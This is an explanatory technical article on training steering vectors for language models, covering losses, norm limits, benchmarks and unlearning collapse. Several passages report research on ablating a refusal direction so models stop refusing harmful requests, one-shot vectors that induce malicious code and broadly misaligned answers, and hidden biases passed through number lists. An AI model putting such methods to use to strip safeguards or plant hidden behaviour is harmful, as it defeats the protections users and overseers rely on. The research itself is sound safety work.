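# Loss functions, regularizers and norm constraints for training steering vectors

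## What is a trained steering vector, and what has to be decided before training one?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing text, to change what it writes. One vector might make a chat model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to any question, and another might make it refuse harmless requests. Prompting changes only the model's input, and fine-tuning changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and can be removed later.

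Researchers can calculate a steering vector directly from the model's activations on example texts. They can also train one, starting from random numbers and adjusting them by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each number in the direction that lowers an error score called the loss. Training lets them optimize directly for the output text they want. It also requires a series of choices, and a poor choice can produce a vector that does nothing or one that badly damages the model's other abilities.

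### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, then passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

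Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network (an MLP), which works on each token separately. Both read the stream and add their result back into it. If $x$ is a token's vector on entering the layer, then

$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}).$$

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

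Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector added from outside enters the computation in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. A single addition at a middle layer can therefore affect every later layer, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens.

### Adding a direction, or removing one

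The basic intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is a token's residual-stream activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$, the steering factor, sets the strength. The length of a vector, its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries: for $v = (3, 4)$ it is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. With $\alpha = 2$ the intervention moves every activation by a distance of 10. So does $\alpha = 1$ with $v = (6, 8)$, which means that a limit on the length of $v$ says little until the factor is settled too.

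The other common intervention, directional ablation, removes a direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, ablation gives $(0, 4)$. Unlike addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount, ablation removes however much of the direction each activation contains.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used both addition and ablation on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights. Adding a "refusal" vector at one layer, on all tokens, made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga. Ablating the same direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. However, ablation has no strength setting, and the altered activation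 may not resemble one the model normally produces. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense when the direction was ablated.

### Training with frozen weights

To train a vector, a researcher picks a layer, fills $v$ with small random numbers and runs the model on a prompt followed by a target text, adding $\alpha v$ at that layer. The model's predictions now depend on $v$. The loss turns those predictions into a single number. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for tracing an error back through a network, then works out how that number would change if each entry of $v$ changed slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. Ordinary training would use gradients to update the weights in every layer. Here the weights stay frozen and only the vector moves:

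$$v \leftarrow v - \eta \, \nabla_v L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cycle then repeats with new examples. For the smallest GPT-2 model this means training 768 numbers while 117 million weights stay put.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target text. For example, if the steered model gives the three tokens of the target "The bridge glows" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.4 \approx 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.92 = 3.22$. Many implementations divide by the number of tokens, which gives 1.07. If training raises the middle probability to 0.8, the total drops to 1.83.

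These probabilities come from teacher forcing, in which the model receives the true target text so far at each position, regardless of what it would have written itself. Suppose the target begins "The bridge", and after "The" the steered model gives "river" a probability of 0.7 and "bridge" 0.2. If it were generating freely, it would probably continue with "river". Under teacher forcing, the loss for "bridge" is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, and the model then predicts the third token from "The bridge". The loss is never computed on text that the steered model generates itself, so a low loss does not guarantee that such text will make sense.

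Cross-entropy measures fit to a target. To measure how far the vector has disturbed the model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities $P$ of the unsteered model with the probabilities $Q$ of the steered one:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

If the unsteered model assigns probability 0.5 to both "Yes" and "No", and the steered model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, because KL divergence depends on their order. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

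### One vector per sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained vectors this way on a frozen copy of the smallest GPT-2. They trained a separate vector for each sentence in a collection from films, books, news and Wikipedia, so that the model would write out that exact sentence given only the vector and a start token. They scored the match with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Vectors added in the middle of the network, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, recovered the sentences perfectly when added at every token and almost perfectly when added only at the first token (99.8 at layer 6). The score was 34 at the very bottom of the network and 6.7 just before the output.

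A vector of 768 numbers can thus hold a whole sentence, possibly by memorising it. To test this, Subramani and colleagues also trained vectors on shuffled sentences and random strings of tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings, so the vectors were drawing on what the model already knew about language. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but a vector trained on a handful of texts may still fail to generalise.

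They also found an early case of a failure that recurs throughout this literature, in which steering produces incoherent text. They subtracted the average vector of positive restaurant reviews from the average vector of negative ones, which gave an offset that could flip a review's sentiment. At low strength, the offset changed nothing. At 1.5 times the offset, a sentence praising the food became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". At twice the offset, it became a fluent complaint.

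### The untrained alternative

Much of the safety research that followed skipped training and used the mean-difference vector, which is the average activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, traces this method to image generation, from which interpretability researchers adopted it in late 2023. Arditi and colleagues built their refusal vector this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They still had to choose among candidates, one for each combination of layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on a validation set.

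Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, of all fixed vectors $v$, the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between $h_- + v$ and $h_+$, where $h_-$ and $h_+$ are paired activations from responses without and with the behaviour. This is because the mean of a set of points, here the differences $h_+ - h_-$, has the smallest average squared distance to them. In their multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours on Llama-7B-Chat, the mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven.

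But those vectors were compared only with other vectors derived from activations, and the theorem concerns distances inside one layer, not the text the model writes after the remaining layers. A trained vector is optimized for that text, because the loss is computed at the output. Training can find a direction that no average of natural activations would give, which is also why a trained vector can push the model into states it never normally reaches.

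### The general objective

Most ways of training a steering vector fit one template:

$$\min_v \; L_{\text{target}}(v) + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\| \le c.$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss for the behaviour the researcher wants. Each $R_k$ penalises something unwanted, and its weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much of the target behaviour the researcher will give up to avoid it. The constant $c$ caps the length of the vector. The researcher computes the loss and penalties with $\alpha v$ added to the model at a chosen layer and set of tokens. Setting every $\lambda_k$ to zero and removing the cap gives the training method used by Subramani and colleagues.

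Each part of the template calls for a decision:

- The target loss can raise the probability of a desired text, as cross-entropy does, or lower the probability of an unwanted one. Preference losses compare two responses and favour one over the other.
- A penalty needs something to protect. With a KL penalty that is usually a retain set, a collection of prompts on which the steered model should behave as before.
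- The length of the vector and the steering factor together fix the strength. A researcher can cap the length during training, rescale the vector afterwards, try out several factors at the end, or train the factor along with the direction.
- The vector can act at one layer or several, and on every token or only a few. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steer with as few as four tokens of the prompt.
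- The training data can be a single sentence or a set of examples. AxBench supplies 144 per concept, half of which express it.
- The direction can be free, or restricted to a mix of directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

### Scoring a steered model

The AxBench task has become a common benchmark for steering. The steered model must answer ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. AxBench uses 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. A second language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately on how well it expresses the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions, chose the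 best factor on half of them and reported the score on the other half.

The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

and it counts as zero if any grade is zero. Consider an answer that is full of bridges and somehow on topic but garbled, with grades 2, 2 and 0. An ordinary average would give it a respectable 1.33, and the harmonic mean gives it 0. A mediocre answer with 1, 1 and 1 scores 1. That is the right order for anyone who wants a usable model. But a vector with no effect at all, whose answers earn 0, 2 and 2, also scores 0, so a low overall score does not reveal whether steering was too weak or too destructive. The three separate grades do.

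On the 9-billion-weight model at layer 20, prompting the model to mention the concept scored 1.075, the mean-difference vector scored 0.322, and a vector trained with cross-entropy came last of all the methods at 0.024. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also trained with cross-entropy but drew the steering factor at random during training instead of fixing it at 1, and their vectors scored 0.788 at the same layer. The 0.024 and 0.788 come from separate studies, so the factor may not explain the whole gap, though Bao and colleagues also blame the fixed factor. Still, seemingly minor training decisions moved a trained vector from far below the mean-difference vector to far above it.

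The overall score is a weaker measure of off-target damage, which is any change that steering causes in abilities or behaviours it was not meant to affect. The instruction grade captures some of this damage. Wu and colleagues found that the grade fell steadily as the steering factor rose, for every method. Damage outside the benchmark's own questions needs other tests. Bao and colleagues gave the 9-billion-weight Gemma a short version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 93% of them unsteered. With vectors trained by cross-entropy and added on every token, it solved 8.6%, averaged over 50 concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead lowered accuracy only to 88.6%, so having to mention an irrelevant concept while doing sums explains only a small part of the drop. Vectors trained with a preference loss had a higher overall steering score than those trained by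 cross-entropy (0.886 against 0.821), but the model solved only 4.2% of the problems with them.

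## What does a vector learn when the loss raises the likelihood of a target text?

Most trained steering vectors start from one objective, which is to make a chosen text more probable as the model's answer to a prompt. Bao and colleagues call it response-only language modelling. For a prompt $x$ and a target response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the loss is

$$L(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_v(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

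where $p_v$ gives the steered model's probabilities. This is the cross-entropy of the previous section, summed over the response only. Researchers usually add the vector to the prompt's tokens too, but no term in the sum scores the prompt.

This loss measures the right thing when the goal is a vector that memorises the target text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), for example, counts a vector as a steering vector for a text only if the model, picking its most probable token at every step, writes out that text word for word. But the loss doesn't measure whether a vector trained on a few examples of a behaviour produces that behaviour in general, which is what some researchers want.

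### One vector, many tokens

Wu and colleagues work out the gradient for a vector added with a fixed steering factor $\alpha$. At a single token it is $\alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's activation. The same vector goes onto every token, so the contributions add up:

$$\nabla_v L = \alpha \sum_t g_t.$$

The sum also includes prompt tokens, because attention carries their altered activations into the response. Training on several examples averages this sum over them.

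Suppose the loss on one token would fall fastest if the vector moved along $(2, 1)$, and the loss on another if it moved along $(2, -1)$. These directions sum to $(4, 0)$, so the shared part remains and the rest cancels. With many varied texts, the vector therefore moves towards whatever makes most tokens in most of the texts more likely, such as the topic or tone. With a single short text, less cancels, so the vector can keep details of that text.

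Tokens to which the unsteered model gives low probability dominate early training. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's logit (its raw score before the model computes probabilities) has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This size is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. In AxBench, the low-probability tokens are largely the words of the concept, since the concept usually has nothing to do with the question.

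The factor $\alpha$ also affects how far each training step moves the activation. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so every entry of the vector changes by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, however large the gradient is. The activation changes by $\alpha$ times that amount. Wu and colleagues trained their vectors on Gemma-2 with learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08 and factors between 2 and 20, so one step could shift an activation entry by up to 1.6, compared with 0.08 for a factor of 1. This may be part of why a fixed factor of 1 did so badly on AxBench.

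### Why the vector keeps growing

Consider a target of one token with one serious competitor. Let $m$ be the margin, the logit of the target minus the logit of the competitor. The probability of the target is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$ and the loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

| Margin $m$ | Probability of the target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

If a vector of length 1 gives a margin of 2, and the margin grows in proportion to length, then lengths of 2 and 3 give margins of 4 and 6. The loss keeps falling as the vector gets longer, so no finite length minimises it. At a margin of 2 the model already writes the target 88% of the time, which is enough for most purposes.

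Under plain gradient descent, the vector's continued growth wouldn't matter much in practice, because it slows sharply as the slope of the loss drops from 0.119 at a margin of 2 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Adam undoes most of that slowing because it scales up small gradients. Bao and colleagues base their analysis of steering-vector training on this property. Unless something else limits its growth, the vector's length then depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate.

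Two things limit how far the loss pushes up the vector's length. First, later layers normalise each activation before using it, so once $\alpha v$ is much longer than the original activation, extra length changes almost nothing. The loss flattens but doesn't rise, and by then the original activation has nearly vanished from the input to those layers. Second, tokens conflict. A vector that raises the probability of "bridge" everywhere also raises it where the target text has "the" or "of", and past some length those errors increase the loss more than better predictions of "bridge" reduce it. The vector therefore has a best length when the target texts are long and varied, but may have none when the target is a few tokens. Wu and colleagues, who trained on dozens of full responses per concept and set weight decay (a standard pull towards zero) to zero, report learned lengths of about 20 to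 30.

Applying such vectors at a higher factor than in training shows what they have learned. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) trained vectors by cross-entropy to make chat models answer a set of questions with one fixed phrase, using 100 steps of Adam at a factor of 1. At a high factor, the models repeated the phrase whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues trained their vectors on whole paragraphs, and at a high factor these produced strings of single words. Asked which herbs to dry, a model steered towards "positive sentiments" at a factor of 40 produced strings of "is", "joyful" and "delightful". Wu and colleagues suspect that this loss mostly finds directions tied to individual words, citing as evidence that their vectors were good at detecting whether an input text contained the concept.

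### What else the target text teaches

The loss scores every token of the response equally, even those unrelated to the intended behaviour, so the vector learns the style of the text along with its content. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target texts for AxBench, and Wu and colleagues print two of them. One answers a request to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* while bringing in online gambling. The ordinary answer lists ten houses, but the target text is a paragraph that names four, likening one to "a solid table game strategy" and another to a slot machine. In the second, the concept is biochemistry, and a plain definition of a fixed asset becomes an extended comparison with proteins and enzymes.

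A vector trained on such texts learns to mention gambling, but also to write in flowing prose, use similes and answer less of the question. Bao and colleagues say that AxBench's training texts model only the concept and leave out the trade-off between including it and following the instruction. Some of the fall in instruction-following under steering may come from the target texts, which themselves follow instructions loosely.

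If the target text includes the end token, which the model uses to close its answer, the loss also trains the vector on when to stop, and so affects answer length. Wu and colleagues found that leaving this token out of training gave high steering scores, though they suspect the language model that graded the answers is biased toward longer ones.

Much of what a vector learns may come from the target's opening words, because the prompt often leaves many beginnings open and the choice affects everything that follows. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the model's own answers when those answers are correct. A vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and full training, largely by making the model more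 likely to begin with the word "To". When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt, accuracy still rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. On a Llama model the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. This evidence is indirect, because the training used no fixed target text. But if every target text opens with the same word, the loss at the first position pushes the vector the same way in every example, so the pushes don't cancel out.

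A text may also carry a trace of the model that wrote it, even if no reader could spot it. Morgulis and Hewitt built on subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on meaningless data from a biased copy of itself picks up the bias. They added a trained vector to a model while it wrote lists of random three-digit numbers. They then trained a new vector on a frozen, unsteered copy of the model, using cross-entropy on 10,000 of those lists. The new vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, while a vector trained on lists from the unsteered model had a similarity near zero. With the new vector added, Qwen responded to short neutral questions such as "Who are you?" with "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", the phrase behind the original vector.

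This is probably not a major concern for someone training ordinary steering vectors. The recovery was weaker for whole phrases than for single words, and it failed in early tests when a system prompt, rather than a vector, had biased the writing model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found the same failure on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They also argue that, for a bias to transfer, the writing model and the learning model must start from the same weights, because the link between a bias and the numbers it produces is close to random and differs from model to model. If so, a vector trained for Gemma on GPT-4o-mini's texts should pick up only their visible style. The risk arises when a model writes its own target texts while being steered, because the new vector could then copy the old one, including its side effects.

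### Aiming at a set loss

Since the loss always rewards a higher probability, one remedy is to choose a target probability in advance and train toward it. Dunefsky does this in a LessWrong post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (2025). He trained each vector on a single example to make Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct insert one malicious snippet into an otherwise ordinary web server. He tested whether the vectors would also produce harmful answers to unrelated questions, and they did.

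The definition takes some care, because the post's main text describes it differently from the appendix. In the appendix, and in Dunefsky's replies to comments, the reference point is the probability that the unsteered model gives the snippet when the prompt explicitly asks for harmful code. The steered model sees a prompt that asks for benign code. With $y$ for the snippet, the loss is

$$L(v) = \big(\log p_v(y \mid x_{\text{benign}}) - 0.75 \, \log p(y \mid x_{\text{harmful}})\big)^2.$$

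Log probabilities are negative, so multiplying by 0.75 raises the target above what the instruction achieves. Dunefsky gives a probability of around $10^{-10}$ for one snippet under the explicit instruction, since the model could write many other malicious lines in many other places. The natural logarithm of that is about $-23.0$, and three quarters of it is $-17.3$, or a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. This target is about 300 times the probability under the instruction, but still tiny. Ordinary cross-entropy would have kept pushing the snippet's probability towards 1.

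This loss sets a target probability for the snippet. Gradient steps raise the snippet's probability when it is below the target and lower it when it is above, so the researcher can keep training without the vector growing to make the snippet ever more certain. A one-sided version, $\max(L, c)$ for an ordinary cross-entropy $L$ and a floor $c$, would stop raising the probability once $L$ reached $c$ but wouldn't lower it after an overshoot. Neither version controls what the vector does on other prompts, and a long vector that hits the target gets the same loss as a short one.

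There is little evidence that this helps. Dunefsky reports that, after he tried various settings, this procedure did a good job of producing general harmful behaviour "without overly promoting a single specific target code snippet". In the comments he suggests that the target loss might explain why the vectors didn't simply memorise their example, and says he will try a run without it, but the post doesn't include one. His other explanation is that a single vector has too few numbers to memorise much. That fits poorly with Subramani and colleagues' finding that 768 numbers can store a whole sentence, since the Qwen vectors have 5,120.

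The vectors trained with the target loss also depended on their examples. The four vectors, one per snippet, had cosine similarities between 0.217 and 0.374, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Random vectors with that many dimensions would have similarities close to 0, so the trained vectors have something in common. But if each vector were the sum of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, a typical similarity of 0.27 would mean that the common part made up only about a quarter of the squared length. The rest would come from the snippet or from chance variation in training.

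Dunefsky also varied the strength of one vector and asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world. At moderate strength, its answers described suppressing dissent. At high strength, they contained code, discussed hacking and repeated the word "flag", which he links to a common kind of cybersecurity exercise. The test used one vector and one question and measured word counts, but it suggests that the vector encoded the specific example even at moderate strength, when the answers didn't show it.

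### Stopping early, or shortening the vector afterwards

A researcher can stop training before the vector overshoots instead of changing the loss. If the vector starts at zero, stopping early also limits its length, because it can move only so far in a given number of steps. That distance depends on the learning rate, which has to suit the model. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, used learning rates of 0.05 for one model and 0.001 for another because their activations differ so much in size.

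That study trained for 500 steps and checked the vectors 15 times on recordings from other speakers. It kept the version with the fewest wrong characters, even if another had a lower loss. *SALSA* (2026), also on speech, stopped training once the word error rate on validation data had failed to improve for three checks. Both had an easy and reliable test because a recording has one correct transcript. Steering towards a concept or a persona has no comparable test. The loss on held-out target texts is a weak substitute if the same model wrote them in the same style as the training texts, because a vector that has learned the style will do well on them too. Judging the text the steered model writes is a better test but takes much more work.

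The third option is to train without restraint and reduce the steering factor afterwards. Morgulis and Hewitt used the largest factor at which the model still wrote proper number lists, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) followed the same rule. This needs no retraining, but it changes only the vector's length. The direction still contains whatever it picked up from the target text's style or opening words, although a smaller factor can produce a different mix of effects, as in Dunefsky's test.

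Bao and colleagues cut the factors to 80% and then 50% of their trained values for vectors added to every token. They measured accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic questions, and how well the steering worked when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept. The smaller factors didn't remove the trade-off between the two. Vectors trained to act on only a few tokens of the prompt gave a better trade-off.

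For a vector trained on one or two examples, training to a fixed target loss seems the most sensible of the three options, because there is no held-out data for early stopping and the unrestrained loss works worst with so few examples. This is a judgement based on how the losses work, since Dunefsky didn't compare his target loss with early stopping or with a shortened vector. The case for it is weaker with dozens of varied examples, because conflicts between tokens already limit the vector's length.

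## Why can a loss that lowers the likelihood of a text break the model?

Sometimes a researcher knows what a model should stop writing, such as an insult, a false claim or a line of malicious code, but has no particular text to put in its place. The obvious approach is to reverse the training described in the previous section and adjust the vector to make the unwanted text less probable. If $p$ is the probability of that text, this means minimising $\log p$ instead of $-\log p$.

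Cross-entropy, $-\log p$, can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the text is certain. Reversing its sign gives $\log p$, which falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero. Lowering the probability from certainty to one in a million reduces this loss by 13.8. Lowering it from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces the loss by another 13.8, even though this second change makes no practical difference to what the model writes.

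Most of the evidence about this loss comes from machine unlearning, in which researchers change a trained model's weights to make it forget certain texts, such as private data. They call training with this loss gradient ascent because it raises the ordinary loss on those texts.

### The push on a single token

Suppose the unwanted text is one token with logit $z$, and its only competitor has a logit of 0. The token's probability is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. If the loss is $\log p$, its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)/p = 1-p$. Cross-entropy has a slope of the same size, but minimizing $\log p$ lowers the logit instead of raising it.

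Two older losses also lower the probability of a text but have a lowest value. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves, and used the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$. It reaches zero when $p$ does, and its push is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss for unlearning, known as NPO, that compares $p$ with $p_{\text{ref}}$, the probability under the original model. They obtained it from a preference loss by dropping the preferred response. In its simplest setting ($\beta = 1$), the loss and its push are

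$$L = 2\log\!\left(1 + \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{p + p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

With $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$, the three losses start with the same push and then separate:

| Probability $p$ | Push from $\log p$ | Push from unlikelihood | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |

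A probability of one in a million is low enough for most purposes. At that point the gradients of unlikelihood and NPO are almost zero, while the gradient of $\log p$ is twice as large as it was at the start.

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradient for every logit in the vocabulary. Lowering the target token's log-probability, $\log p$, pushes its logit down in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other logit up in proportion to that token's current probability. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by lowering the target's logit or by raising other logits until the target's probability collapses, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also points out. Both can continue without limit.

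### Why damage is a cheap way to lower the loss

The problem is worse for a whole text, because its log probability is a sum over tokens. The table compares four steered models on a text of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the unsteered model, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The unlikelihood loss is summed over tokens, and $p$ in NPO is the probability of the whole text.

| Steered model | $\log p$ | Unlikelihood | NPO |
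|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −13.9 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| Fluent, but one token of the text falls to $10^{-6}$ | −27.0 | 13.2 | 0.000004 |
| Fluent, but one token of the text falls to $10^{-100}$ | −243.4 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Random noise, with every token equally likely | −230.3 | 0.0002 | 0 |

A researcher would want the model that gives one token a probability of $10^{-6}$, because it will almost never write the text and can still write everything else. Under $\log p$, a model that produces random noise scores better than this one by about 203, and a model that pushes a single token's probability far enough below $10^{-6}$ scores better still.

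A loss that lowers the likelihood of a text can break the model because the probability of almost every text depends on the model's general abilities. A model gives "States" a high probability after "United" because it has learned English. Any disturbance large enough to badly damage that ability lowers the probability of the unwanted text along with every other text. Many directions in activation space probably do this, while few suppress only the unwanted text. The loss also favours endless repetition of a single word over noise. Uniform noise over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of one in 100,000, and a model that is certain of some irrelevant token can push the unwanted ones far below that.

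The unlikelihood column shows that a loss with a lowest value can still break the model. Summed over a whole text, unlikelihood also rewards noise, because it penalises every predictable token, including the harmless ones. Its push on a token equals the token's probability $p$, so it is strongest on tokens that any fluent writer would choose. Welleck and colleagues avoided this by penalising only selected tokens, such as words already in the passage, and by adding ordinary cross-entropy for the correct next word. With NPO, once one token has made the text improbable, further damage barely lowers the loss.

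### Collapse in unlearning

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They measured forgetting by comparing the resulting model statistically with one never trained on those authors, and damage by testing its general abilities and real-world knowledge.

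Under gradient ascent, the model's general abilities quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly, peaking at the sixth training step when the task was to forget 1% of the authors. It then got worse, since a broken model doesn't resemble one that never saw the data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simple logistic regression, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) similarly proves that gradient ascent makes weights and gradients grow without bound in small neural networks.

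*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported an equally fast collapse, in which gradient ascent on TOFU ruined the general abilities of Llama-3 models within tens of steps. *UNO* (2025) describes the same effect in an image generator trained on handwritten digits, which had to forget the digit 1. After 49 updates it had forgotten every digit, even when the training also included ordinary descent to preserve the others.

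A user who tests only whether the model still writes fluent text might also not notice the damage. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), gradient ascent made a secret harder to extract from small Qwen-2.5 models but destroyed the refusal behaviour that safety training had given them. The training combined the forgetting loss with losses for skills and safety, but none of the six weightings tried prevented this. Scores for refusal behaviour ran from −15 to −33 for the model with 0.5 billion weights and from −33 to −55 for the one with 1.5 billion, where any negative score means that unlearning moved refusals further from those of a model with only safety training.

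### Would a single vector collapse too?

All of these experiments changed the weights. No published experiment seems to have trained a single steering vector by minimising $\log p$ alone, so nobody has directly shown whether such a vector collapses. Wu and colleagues tested steering that suppresses a concept, but they compared cross-entropy with preference losses.

The closest case is *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026), which trained one vector of 4,096 numbers to stop LLaVA-v1.5, a model that describes images, from mentioning objects that aren't there. The vector was trained on two captions written by the model itself. Cross-entropy raised the probability of the better caption, and the unlikelihood loss lowered the probability of the worse one. A penalty kept the vector near a reference point computed from images. The share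 of captions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 28.8%, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 81.0% to 77.3%.

So a vector trained partly by suppression can work without breaking the model. But Shi and colleagues report tests of only the training example, the layer and the strength. They don't report a test of the suppression loss alone, so the promoted caption or the penalty may have prevented a collapse. The same method increased hallucinations when it acted on layers 10 to 22 with a strength factor above 1.

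In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) froze the model and used the unbounded loss to train small modules that edit the activation of the prompt's last token at three layers. These modules are more flexible than a steering vector, because the edit depends on the activation and a trained gate switches it off for unrelated prompts. The loss combined gradient ascent on the unwanted answers with ordinary training on others. When Mistral 7B had to forget 10% of the TOFU data, both this method and training all the weights reduced its recall of the unwanted answers to almost nothing. Its average score on other questions fell from 0.710 to 0.595 with the modules and to 0.396 with full training.

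This suggests that freezing the weights reduces the damage, but the gate explains some of the benefit, and Ren and colleagues also stopped training once the forgetting loss passed a threshold. Without the gate, the modules still preserved more general ability than full training but forgot less. Cha and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small correction to them. With LoRA, the 125-million-weight GPT-Neo hadn't forgotten the chosen texts after 20 passes through the data. With more passes or a higher learning rate, it forgot them but lost much of its reasoning and dialogue ability, so LoRA's small capacity delayed the damage but didn't prevent it.

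In most current models, a normalisation step just before the output fixes the size of the final activation, and the weights that turn it into logits are frozen. A steering vector therefore can't make the logits grow without bound, as training those weights can. *BLADE* (2026), a paper on unlearning, calculates that if no logit exceeds $B$ in size and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, every token keeps a probability of at least $e^{-2B}/V$. With $B = 30$ and $V = 100{,}000$, the lowest possible $\log p$ is about −71.5 per token, whereas giving every token equal probability yields −11.5. The loss does have a lowest value for a vector, but the model becomes useless long before the loss reaches it.

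A vector also can't be selective in the way weight training can. Ren and colleagues found that models trained to unlearn data by gradient ascent or NPO still recognised that data and treated it as a signal to suppress their answers. When a question about a forgotten author appeared next to an ordinary question, the models answered the ordinary one worse too. Without that signal, they answered normally far more often. A fixed vector is applied whether or not such a signal is present, so any damage it does probably reaches unrelated prompts as well. That damage can be severe, since Bao and colleagues' vectors badly impaired arithmetic even when trained with cross-entropy.

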